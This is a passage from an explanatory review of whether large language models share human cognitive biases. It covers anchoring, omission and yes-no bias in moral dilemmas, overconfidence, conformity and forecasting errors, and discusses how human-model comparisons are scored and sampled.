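# Do AI agents share human cognitive biases? Amplified, novel and inverted biases in large language models

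## What it means for a model's bias to match a human one

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. Psychologists have described more than 180 of them in people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so they might be expected to share these biases, and in some experiments they do. In others, the model's bias is stronger than the human one, absent or reversed, and a few biases in models have no clear human counterpart. These cases are hard to tell apart because "biased" and "human-like" refer to different comparisons, and some studies make only one of them.

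### Anchoring, the standard example

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that got a 10 and 45 in groups that got a 65, even though everyone had watched the number come off a wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

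Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. In their explanation, people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. Anchoring is a bias rather than carelessness because the errors go towards the anchor instead of in both directions.

### How a model learns, and what makes it an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in detail the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model, which learns to predict the words that come next. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model on examples of good answers and use people's judgements of its outputs to reward the kind that people prefer. The model's parametric knowledge is what it knows after training without looking anything up. This knowledge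 stops at the training cutoff, the latest date the training data covers.

Human biases could enter a model during pretraining or fine-tuning. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that patterns of word use already carry human habits of judgement, so a model that learns the patterns also picks up the habits. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) points to fine-tuning as well, since people write the instructions and supply the feedback. These are good reasons to expect some resemblance between model and human biases, but they do not establish how much. Fine-tuning might even make a model more consistent than the people who judge its answers, if those people prefer answers that follow textbook statistics.

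An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching, choosing and buying, rather than only answering questions. Developers build one by giving a model a goal, a memory, tools such as a web browser, and software, known as scaffolding, that connects the parts. A biased judgement has more direct consequences in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent acts on it. The order of a product list might slightly skew a chatbot's recommendation, but it can change which toaster a shopping agent buys.

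### Distance from the right answer, distance from people

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows why one measure is not enough. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Students were asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies born were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from 50 per cent. Of 95 students, 21 chose the smaller hospital, 21 chose the larger, and 53 thought the two would be about the same.

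Suppose three models each give a different answer to the hospital problem. The first always picks the smaller hospital, which is correct but unlike most people's answer. The second always answers "about the same", which is the wrong answer most people give. The third always picks the larger hospital, which is wrong and also unlike most people's answer. Scoring only correctness would group the second and third models together, and scoring only resemblance to the typical person would group the first and third.

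The same separation appears in real data. Suppose the grass is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that it rained should make the sprinkler a less likely cause. This inference is called explaining away. People tend to make it too weakly, and they also tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other even when the two are independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared models with a human baseline, which is how people perform on the same task. Most of the models explained away more strongly than people did, and most treated independent causes as independent. These models therefore differ from people in the direction of correct probabilistic reasoning.

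Using correctness as a yardstick is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as correct. Dentella and colleagues give the example of two treatments, one with a 10 per cent mortality rate and one with a 90 per cent survival rate. Most people prefer the second, though the two rates are equivalent. Textbooks treat this framing effect as an error, but Dentella and colleagues reply that it can be a sensible adaptation to context, since a physician may choose a hopeful or a gloomy frame in light of the medical alternatives. This objection has some force for framing but much less for the hospital problem, where arithmetic determines the correct answer.

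### Wrong in a human way, or wrong in some other way

In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve problems from the psychology literature. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers ran each problem ten times on each model and classified every answer by both standards in a two-way grid.

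| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Right, by sound reasoning | The error that people typically make |
| **Not human-like** | Right, by faulty reasoning | Any other error, including sound reasoning followed by the wrong final answer |

All seven models made non-human errors more often than typical human ones. GPT-3.5 made the human errors more often than any other model, in 21.7 per cent of its responses, but it made other errors in about 44 per cent. For GPT-4, the figures were 4.2 and 15 per cent. The same model would also answer the same problem well on one run and badly on the next.

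Whether a response counts as human-like can depend on whether it is judged by its conclusion or its reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, but people typically think it makes no difference. In one response, the smallest Llama 2 model also concluded that it makes no difference, after stating that staying would lose and switching would win. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classified this response as neither correct nor human-like because the reasoning was incoherent, although the conclusion matched the typical human error.

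The percentages have three limitations. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested no people themselves and took the typical human answer from earlier psychology papers. They ran the chatbots in August and September 2023, so the models are old. The "human-like" row also includes every correct answer with sound reasoning. GPT-4 was human-like in 73.3 per cent of its responses, but correct solutions made up 69.2 points of that. A model that solved all twelve problems perfectly would count as 100 per cent human-like, even though psychologists made these problems famous because people get them wrong. The grid is good for separating kinds of error, but it cannot be used to judge whether a model's bias is as strong as a person's.

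### Putting a number on a bias

Measuring the strength of a bias requires a different design, a pair of prompts that differ in one irrelevant feature. Malberg and colleagues built thousands of such pairs. In their anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must decide how much of a resource to allocate, choosing from eleven options between 0 and 100 per cent. The control prompt asks only for that choice. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 per cent. Nothing else changes, so a systematic difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of the number.

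Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether longer reasoning makes models less biased, turns this gap into a signed bias score:

*s = k × (mean under treatment − mean under control) / (n − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of answer options, and the means are averages over repeated runs. On a scale from 1 to *n*, the largest possible shift is *n* − 1, so the division keeps *s* between −1 and +1. The factor *k* is +1 if the human bias would raise the option number and −1 if it would lower it. A positive score means the model shifts in the direction the psychology literature reports for people, and a negative score means it shifts the opposite way. The absolute value of *s* measures the strength of the bias.

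In an invented example on a 7-point scale, the model's mean answer is 3.0 under control and 4.2 under treatment. The human bias would also push answers up, so *k* = +1 and *s* = (4.2 − 3.0) / 6 = 0.20. If the options were in reverse order, the means would be 5.0 and 3.8. The raw difference would be negative, but *k* would be −1, so the score would still be 0.20.

The score measures consistency, which is only part of being correct. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. That gap is the bias, because the order of the factors doesn't change the product. But the true product is 40,320, so both medians were far too low. If both had been 512, there would have been no gap, but the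 estimates would still have been wrong. Similarly, the irrelevant feature doesn't affect a model that scores zero, but the model may still give a bad answer in both conditions.

Different studies do not always score bias on the same scale. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift between two answers by the larger answer, rather than by the length of the answer scale. Their method scores a move from option 3 to option 4 as 0.25 and a move from 6 to 7 as 0.14. Kraishan's formula scores both as 0.17.

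### Five outcomes

Now suppose that people also do the invented task, and researchers score them with the same formula and the same *k*. A score of zero means perfect consistency, so the model's distance from zero measures its bias. Its distance from the human score measures how much it differs from people. In the cases below, the model's score stays at 0.20 and only the human score changes.

| Model's score | People's score | Distance from people | Label |
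|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Mirrored |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Amplified |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Novel |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Inverted |

A mirrored bias runs in the same direction as the human one and is about as strong. An amplified bias, also called a bias echo, runs in the same direction but is stronger. A novel bias is a systematic preference in the model that people do not show on the same task. An inverted bias runs in the opposite direction to the human one. A bias is absent when people show it but the model shows little or no bias on the same task.

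In the last row of the table, the model's score is positive, but its bias is opposite to the human one. A positive score means that the model moved in the direction earlier research found in people, because *k* comes from that research. If people move the other way on this particular task, their responses are the better guide to the human direction.

A weaker bias is easily mistaken for an inverted one. If people score 0.30 on a measure where zero means no bias and a model scores 0.10, the model's bias is weaker but runs in the same direction. Subtracting the human score from the model's gives −0.20, but the minus sign means only that the model's score is lower. Similarly, if people choose the first of two equal offers 70 per cent of the time and a model does so 60 per cent of the time, both favour the first offer. The model's preference would be inverted only if it chose the first offer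 less than 50 per cent of the time. Researchers still disagree about one claimed inversion, which concerns the papers that models cite compared with those that scientists cite.

The test for "about the same strength" should also allow for sampling error. An average bias of 0.20 in a model and 0.17 in a human sample may differ only by chance, particularly when each average comes from a few dozen answers.

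### Why the label depends on testing people

The model in the table received four different labels although its behaviour never changed. A study that measures only the model can therefore report that a bias exists and how large it is, but it cannot show that the bias is amplified or novel, because both labels require a comparison with people. A model that favours the third item in a list may have a quirk of its own, or people may favour the third item too. Dentella and colleagues mention a "yes-no bias" as one that researchers have found only in models, but the strength of such a claim depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for the same bias in people.

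Absent and inverted biases are a partial exception. Kraishan tested no people and took the human direction from the benchmark. A score near zero then suggests that the bias is absent, and a score clearly below zero suggests that it is inverted. Both readings assume that people would shift in the usual direction on those exact vignettes, which is often reasonable.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes AI as "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". This general claim can hold only for individual biases, and only where people given the same task have shown a smaller shift than the model.

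*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a case that does meet the test. It compared 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with published human data. One task was the Stroop test, in which the subject names the colour of a word and ignores what it spells. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent, a drop about seven times as large. The tasks were not identical, since the models read a written colour label instead of seeing coloured ink and had no time limit. Even so, the effect runs in the same direction and is much larger in the models, so "amplified" is a fair description.

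Another of their tasks shows why a shared pattern of errors may not be enough to call a bias mirrored. The subject sees a stream of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for near-misses than for ordinary letters, but the models did so for 33 per cent of the ordinary letters, compared with 7 per cent for people.

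A human baseline also helps to check the task itself. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could see that their number came from a wheel. In Malberg and colleagues' allocation test, however, the prompt gives no sign that 87 per cent is arbitrary, and a sensible manager might take the question as a hint about what is normal. If people who read the same prompt shift just as far, the model's bias mirrors the human one, whether or not the shift is an error.

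## Experiments that give people and models the same problems

The strongest comparisons come from studies that recruit their own human participants, because the researchers can give people and models the same wording and options and score their answers the same way. Other studies make weaker comparisons, using human results from older experiments.

### The first tests on GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on classic experiments on decision-making and causal reasoning. GPT-3 solved many of the short written problems as well as people did, or better. But it did badly at causal reasoning, and small changes to a problem's wording could make it answer wrongly. One likely reason for this sensitivity to wording is that the original problems had been in print for decades, so GPT-3 could have learned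 them with their solutions.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs five cents. As the models grew larger and more fluent, they gave more of the intuitive wrong answers that people give, but these errors largely disappeared with ChatGPT, even when it could not write out its reasoning first.

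A human-like bias appeared in one company's models and then disappeared within a few years, so any result of this kind should be reported with its date. Most direct comparisons with people used models from 2024, which are now several generations old.

### Moral dilemmas: doing nothing and answering "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm by inaction as more acceptable than harm by action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and models. Its first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the greater good, such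 as whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this held whether or not the action would break a moral rule. This matters because breaking a rule usually requires action, so a model that simply followed rules would often choose inaction and appear to have an omission bias.

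Cheung and colleagues then recruited another 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found a second bias. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was rephrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. It is contradictory to answer "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?"

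Two wordings of the question are enough to reveal that contradiction, but distinguishing it from omission bias requires a second situation, in which helping means staying where you are. Two wordings of each situation make four questions, which three imaginary respondents would answer as follows.

| Situation | Question | Always helps | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
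| You are on the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you stay with your roommate? | Yes | Yes | No |

All three respondents answer "no" to the third question, but for different reasons. If researchers asked a model only that question, they could not tell whether its "no" came from kindness, passivity or a habit of saying "no".

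404 Media reports the size of the "no" bias on everyday dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap. Cheung and colleagues describe the "no" bias as one that people do not have, which would make it novel. It would be better described as amplified if the human gap also ran towards "no" and was larger than chance would explain.

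Whether omission bias is amplified or novel also depends on the dilemmas. It is amplified in the first study's moral dilemmas. In the everyday dilemmas, which 491 people answered, Dolan reports that the models showed a strong omission bias and people did not, so the bias is novel in that setting.

404 Media describes a similar pattern in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Cheung and colleagues found the models more altruistic than people overall, and these figures suggest that at least part of the difference was a preference for inaction.

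Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, one that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, while the other two did not.

The Centaur result suggests that further training does not produce these biases by itself. Something in the training for chat seems to produce them, perhaps because the people who judge a chatbot's answers see only one wording of a question, and a cautious answer looks good to them. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from chat fine-tuning.

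### What a "no" from a newer model means

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which had no human participants, also found that models lean towards "no". This is the opposite of *acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers know well in people. Replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

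*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) followed up the work of Cheung and colleagues by testing ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study had no human participants, but its results show whether the yes-no bias persists and what it consists of.

A model that answers "no" to a question ending "yes or no" rejects the proposal, produces the word "no" and picks the option printed last, all at the same time. Huang varied these separately by switching between "approve" and "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B. Each resulting score ranges from −1 to +1, and a negative score for the answer word means a pull towards "no".

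Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall score, −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the option for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced the words, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference between approving and rejecting, so its many "no" answers are not evidence of moral caution.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning turned off, it scored only −0.08 on the ordinary reworded question, which would have suggested no bias, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured "yes". The 2024 models' tendency to say "no" is therefore not a general trait of language models, although all ten newer models had some bias of this kind in at least one setting. Reasoning reduced the largest effects, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall score 0.70 closer to zero, but it did not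 remove every component of the bias in every model.

Huang also found a simple way to avoid the problem: have the models write their decisions in their own words, and have a second model classify each statement. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the statements they both scored. Anyone who uses a model to approve or block actions therefore has a good reason not to rely on a single yes-or-no question.

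### Confidence

Overconfidence is easier to score than a moral choice. If someone gives a hundred answers and is 80 per cent confident in each, about eighty should be right. For *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning problems that the models were unlikely to have met in training. They asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, all from 2024 or earlier. The human participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and each answered ten problems from a pool of 2,000.

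People got 66 per cent of the problems right but thought they had got 70 per cent right, an overestimate of 4 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and o1 was slightly more accurate, but the models' overestimates ranged from 20 per cent for o1 to 60 per cent for GPT-3.5. This is one of the clearest cases of an amplified bias, because the models erred in the same direction as people on the same problems, by at least five times as much.

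Despite the difference on average, people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about equally overconfident when they reported 100 per cent confidence. At that level, people were right 81 per cent of the time, which is close to the figures for the two models.

Below full confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, while that of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25. At those rates, a person who is 90 per cent confident is right about 76 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o is right about 56 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. At the bottom of the scale, people who reported 50 per cent confidence were right 54 per cent of the time, so they slightly underrated themselves.

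Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap in confidence arises because a person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may remember knowing little about Roman history, whereas a model has no comparable way to detect what its training left out. This is plausible, but the experiment measures the gap without testing its cause.

A second experiment tested how people respond to a model's advice. Participants answered a problem, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own answer and their confidence. Some also saw how confident the model was. A control group could revise without any advice.

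The model's advice raised people's accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points (at least doubling) when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points (nearly tripling) when they also saw the model's confidence.

Most of this came from participants whose initial confidence was below the median. Seeing the answer together with the model's confidence raised their accuracy by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1 points. Participants who were initially confident changed little. When the model's stated confidence was between 80 and 90 per cent, which is low for a model, its advice did not improve accuracy but still made people more overconfident.

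Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the person does next. Someone who only has to pick the right answer is better off with the advice. An investor who stakes more money when more confident could lose money because of it, even while being right more often.

### Repeated choices with feedback

The experiments on dilemmas and confidence use unrelated problems, but an agent often makes the same kind of choice many times and sees the results, so how it learns matters as well as what it ends up choosing. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 Prolific participants choose between two options 100 times. Participants didn't know the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options paid. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, played the same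 games, with 40 runs for each combination of model, game and way of presenting the history.

In one game, the safe option always gives 0 points. The risky option gives +1 nine times in ten and −10 one time in ten, so it loses 0.1 points per round on average. A player who wants the most points should learn to avoid it, but people chose it 71 per cent of the time, as if the rare large loss counted for less than it should. Psychologists call this underweighting of rare events. In a second game the signs are reversed, so the risky option usually loses 1 point and occasionally wins 10. People mostly avoided it, even though it is the better option.

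Both models showed the same bias in the first game, and Gemini showed it clearly in the second. The table gives the share of choices for the risky option or, in the last game, for the better option. The ranges cover two ways of presenting the history, as a running chat or as a full list in every prompt. The last column gives the rate expected from a player who always picks the option that paid more in the previous round.

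| Game | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Copying the last winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or usually +1 and rarely −10 | 71% | 74–85% | 82–90% | 90% |
| Always 0, or usually −1 and rarely +10 | 28% | 14–16% | 33–49% | 10% |
| 6 half the time, or 9 the other half | 65% | 50–61% | 51–53% | 50% |

Judging by the first row alone, both models amplify the bias. The second row fits this pattern less well, because GPT-4o mini chose the better, risky option more often than people did. On average, though, a reader would conclude from these percentages that people and models share a weakness.

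People and models both appear to neglect rare events, but for different reasons. Choosing whichever option did better in the last round would make a model seem to neglect them, because in nine rounds out of ten the rare event did not happen in the round before. This rule matched between 78 and 91 per cent of the models' choices, averaged over four games, and 67 per cent of people's. The models nearly always avoided the risky option immediately after a loss of 10, but the effect of the loss had almost vanished one round later.

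The surprise of a rare loss made people more likely to switch options, whichever one they had chosen. After the risky option lost 10 points, 33 per cent of those who had chosen it switched away, compared with 22 per cent after an ordinary gain. People who had chosen the safe option also switched more, 58 per cent of the time compared with 48, even though this meant moving to the option that had just shown a large loss. People's sensitivity to the rare loss was lowest three rounds after it and then gradually returned. Horowitz and Plonsky found neither pattern in the models.

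"Mirrored" may therefore describe only the average choices in this game. People and models could follow different rules that happen to produce similar averages under its payoffs, and their averages might differ in another game. Someone using these models to predict how people react to a sudden loss would get the average about right but the next choice wrong.

### Following a majority

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a participant judged which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but several others in the room, all working for Asch, answered first. On most trials they all chose the same wrong line, and participants gave the same wrong answer in about a third of these trials.

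*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted this experiment to models that can read images. The model sees a reference line and two comparison lines, A and B, and reads a list of answers that earlier participants supposedly gave. It then answers with one letter. The researchers measured conformity as the probability that the model assigned to the wrong letter. They also used one task with colours and another with numbers of dots. The models came from four open-weight families (Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral) and answered correctly without the list.

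In people, conformity rises until three or four others have given the wrong answer, then levels off when people give the wrong answer in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. In most of the models, it kept rising as the number of others giving the wrong answer grew towards ten, and some models gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off as it does in people. Like people, the models conformed more when the images were harder. A model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on how much it conformed, so a more capable model does not necessarily conform less.

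A model that takes other people's answers into account may simply be reasoning well, because those answers are usually evidence. Two results suggest that this does not fully explain the models' conformity. Most of the models conformed more when the prompt presented their answer as public than when it presented it as private, although the evidence was the same. They also conformed more when the prompt described the others as scientists, policemen or judges, and less when it described them as children or chatbots, although a judge, for example, has no special authority on which of two colours matches a third.

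This may not be amplified conformity, because Bellina and colleagues took the human figures from older studies and the tasks differ in a way that inflates the models' scores. Asch's participants chose among three lines, while the models chose between two options. A model that the list only made undecided would therefore give the wrong answer a probability of 50 per cent, which is above the human range. Some models came close to 100 per cent, however, and indecision cannot explain those scores.

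Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) got much lower figures in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which tested twelve open-weight models on nine text-based tasks, including a written version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model saw seven unanimous wrong answers. On average, the models gave up their own answer for the group's in 13.3 per cent of trials, and in 6.7 per cent when prompted to reason first. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 32 per cent from a 1990 experiment. By this measure, the models show the same bias as people, but more weakly.

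The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, because Bellina and colleagues used images and recorded probabilities, while Soffer and colleagues used text and counted changed answers. Models also vary widely. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8 per cent of trials, and none of the other eleven exceeded 16.9 per cent. There is no single answer to whether models conform more than people until somebody gives both the same trials.

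Soffer and colleagues mainly studied how conformity depends on who the others are. When the seven wrong answers came from the participant's own group, conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent in the human experiment and from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent in the models. When the answers came from another group, it fell to 8 per cent in people and 7.6 per cent in models. A meaningless division into "Group Blue" and "Group Green" was enough to produce these shifts. Models also conformed more to a majority labelled as AI assistants (17.4 per cent) than to one labelled as human (11.8 per cent).

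The models differ most from people in how they respond to an ally. In Asch's experiments, one other person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Bellina and colleagues found something similar in a Qwen model, which conformed much less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct. But in the experiments with labelled groups, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally came from outside, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. This looks like an inverted bias, but Asch's participants had no group labels, so it is unknown whether people would conform more or less in the same situation.

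The evidence on current commercial models is from October 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) replaces Asch's lines with a choice of words, a task meant to suit language models better. All six frontier models it covers conformed, so conformity persists in the newest models. They moved most readily towards words they might have produced anyway, quite often towards words close in meaning to their own choice, and almost never towards words distant in meaning. Because the task was designed for models, there is no human result to compare with theirs.

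### Forecasting errors before ChatGPT

If models pick up human biases from text, their mistakes should resemble the ones people made before chatbots were widely used. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and product launches. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT.

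That figure is a correlation between average errors by topic, so it doesn't show that models and people went wrong on the same questions. For each question, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Forecasting 0.7 for something that never happens is an error of +0.7. Spiro averaged these errors within each of five topics, then correlated the models' five averages with the people's.

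| Topic | Questions before ChatGPT | Models' average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |

The correlation is high, but with only five pairs of numbers it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also depends heavily on technology, where both models and people expected far more to happen than did. Without that topic, which had 16 questions, the correlation falls to about 0.55.

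A correlation also doesn't show whether the errors are the same size. In technology and geopolitics, the models' bias is close to the human one. In economics and health, the models expected too many events to happen, while people were about right on average, so the bias there looks novel. These labels are tentative because there are so few questions in each topic.

Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The figures are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if technology questions tended to be about events that don't happen on time. The correlation was −0.28 after ChatGPT's release, and chance could easily have produced the change between the two periods.

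Across all 568 questions, the three models' errors correlate with one another at 0.77 on average, which Spiro calls the most robust finding. Some of this correlation would arise even without shared bias, because the models forecast the same outcomes. If two forecasters say 40 per cent every time, and 40 per cent of the events happen, neither is biased, but their errors correlate perfectly because the same events surprise them both. The rest of the correlation may come from shared bias.

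Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters' answers had moved closer to the models' after ChatGPT became available. Across 179 questions open at the time, Spiro found no such shift after removing movement towards the true outcome. However, the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and these forecasters are unusually skilled. Sun and colleagues found a clear influence when they showed ordinary participants a model's answer directly.

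### Who counts as "people", and how many models make a sample

A hundred runs of a model show how consistently it answers one prompt, but comparisons with people tend to treat them like a hundred participants. People vary in age, knowledge and temperament, so the spread of their answers indicates how another hundred people would probably answer. When Sun and colleagues repeated their test five times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers changed in each round, so the extra runs added almost no information.

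More runs make a model's average more precise, so a tiny difference from the human average can look highly significant. The result would still describe only one model and a particular set of problems. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based the margins of error on the number of dilemmas, which was at most eighteen. Soffer and colleagues compared averages across their twelve models, which is a better guide to how another model might behave. Testing four models, as Cheung and colleagues did, can show that a bias is common among leading systems of one period, but it reveals little about the next generation.

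The human samples also have limits. Prolific participants are paid volunteers, and Horowitz and Plonsky's spent less than five minutes on average on 100 choices. Cheung and colleagues did better by matching their first sample to the US population, but it still covered only one country. The choice of country is likely to matter especially for moral questions. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other societies. Conformity also varies with culture, so a model could conform less than participants in one country and more than those in another.

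## Large test batteries run on many models

Experiments with human participants usually cover only a few biases, because every new problem needs volunteers to answer it. In a test battery, researchers instead turn textbook biases into thousands of short decision problems, give them to many models, and rely on older psychology papers for the direction in which people would err. They can then compare many biases and models on one scale. But without people answering the same problems, they cannot tell whether a model mirrors a human bias or amplifies it, and their conclusions depend on whether people would err in the same direction on the new problems as in the older studies.

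### From a textbook bias to 30,000 tests

Malberg and colleagues developed a method that several later studies reuse. They ranked a list of 188 biases by how many publications discuss them in connection with management, and kept thirty that they could test on a model. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template by hand, based on the psychology literature, with gaps to fill in. GPT-4o then filled the gaps to suit 200 scenarios, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to start the last phase of a trial. With five versions of each combination of bias and scenario, there were 30,000 tests.

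In the framing test, the model rates something on a 7-point scale after reading a percentage. In an invented example, the control prompt says that a supplier delivers 85 per cent of its orders on time, and the treatment prompt says that it delivers 15 per cent late. The facts are the same, so a difference between the ratings is a framing effect. People tend to rate the negative description lower, so a model that does the same gets a positive score.

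The templates keep the logic of an experiment fixed while the story changes, so a result doesn't depend on one story. The researchers read 300 of the finished tests and found only three with flaws that could affect the result. Running the models for the whole project cost just $794.

The twenty models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, were current in 2024 or earlier. Most of the thirty biases had positive average scores on a scale from −1 to +1. Framing averaged +0.41, anchoring +0.39 and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, +0.33. Two biases, status quo bias and the disposition effect, had strongly negative averages. The models tended to prefer change to leaving things as they were, and to sell the asset that had fallen, whereas human investors tend to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Larger or more capable models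 were not clearly less biased.

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that answered at random. Its positive and negative scores cancelled out to an average of zero, as expected, but its average score ignoring sign was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models. A large gap between two single answers can therefore be noise, and researchers who report only the size of such gaps may mistake erratic answers for biased ones.

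### What the older literature can and cannot supply

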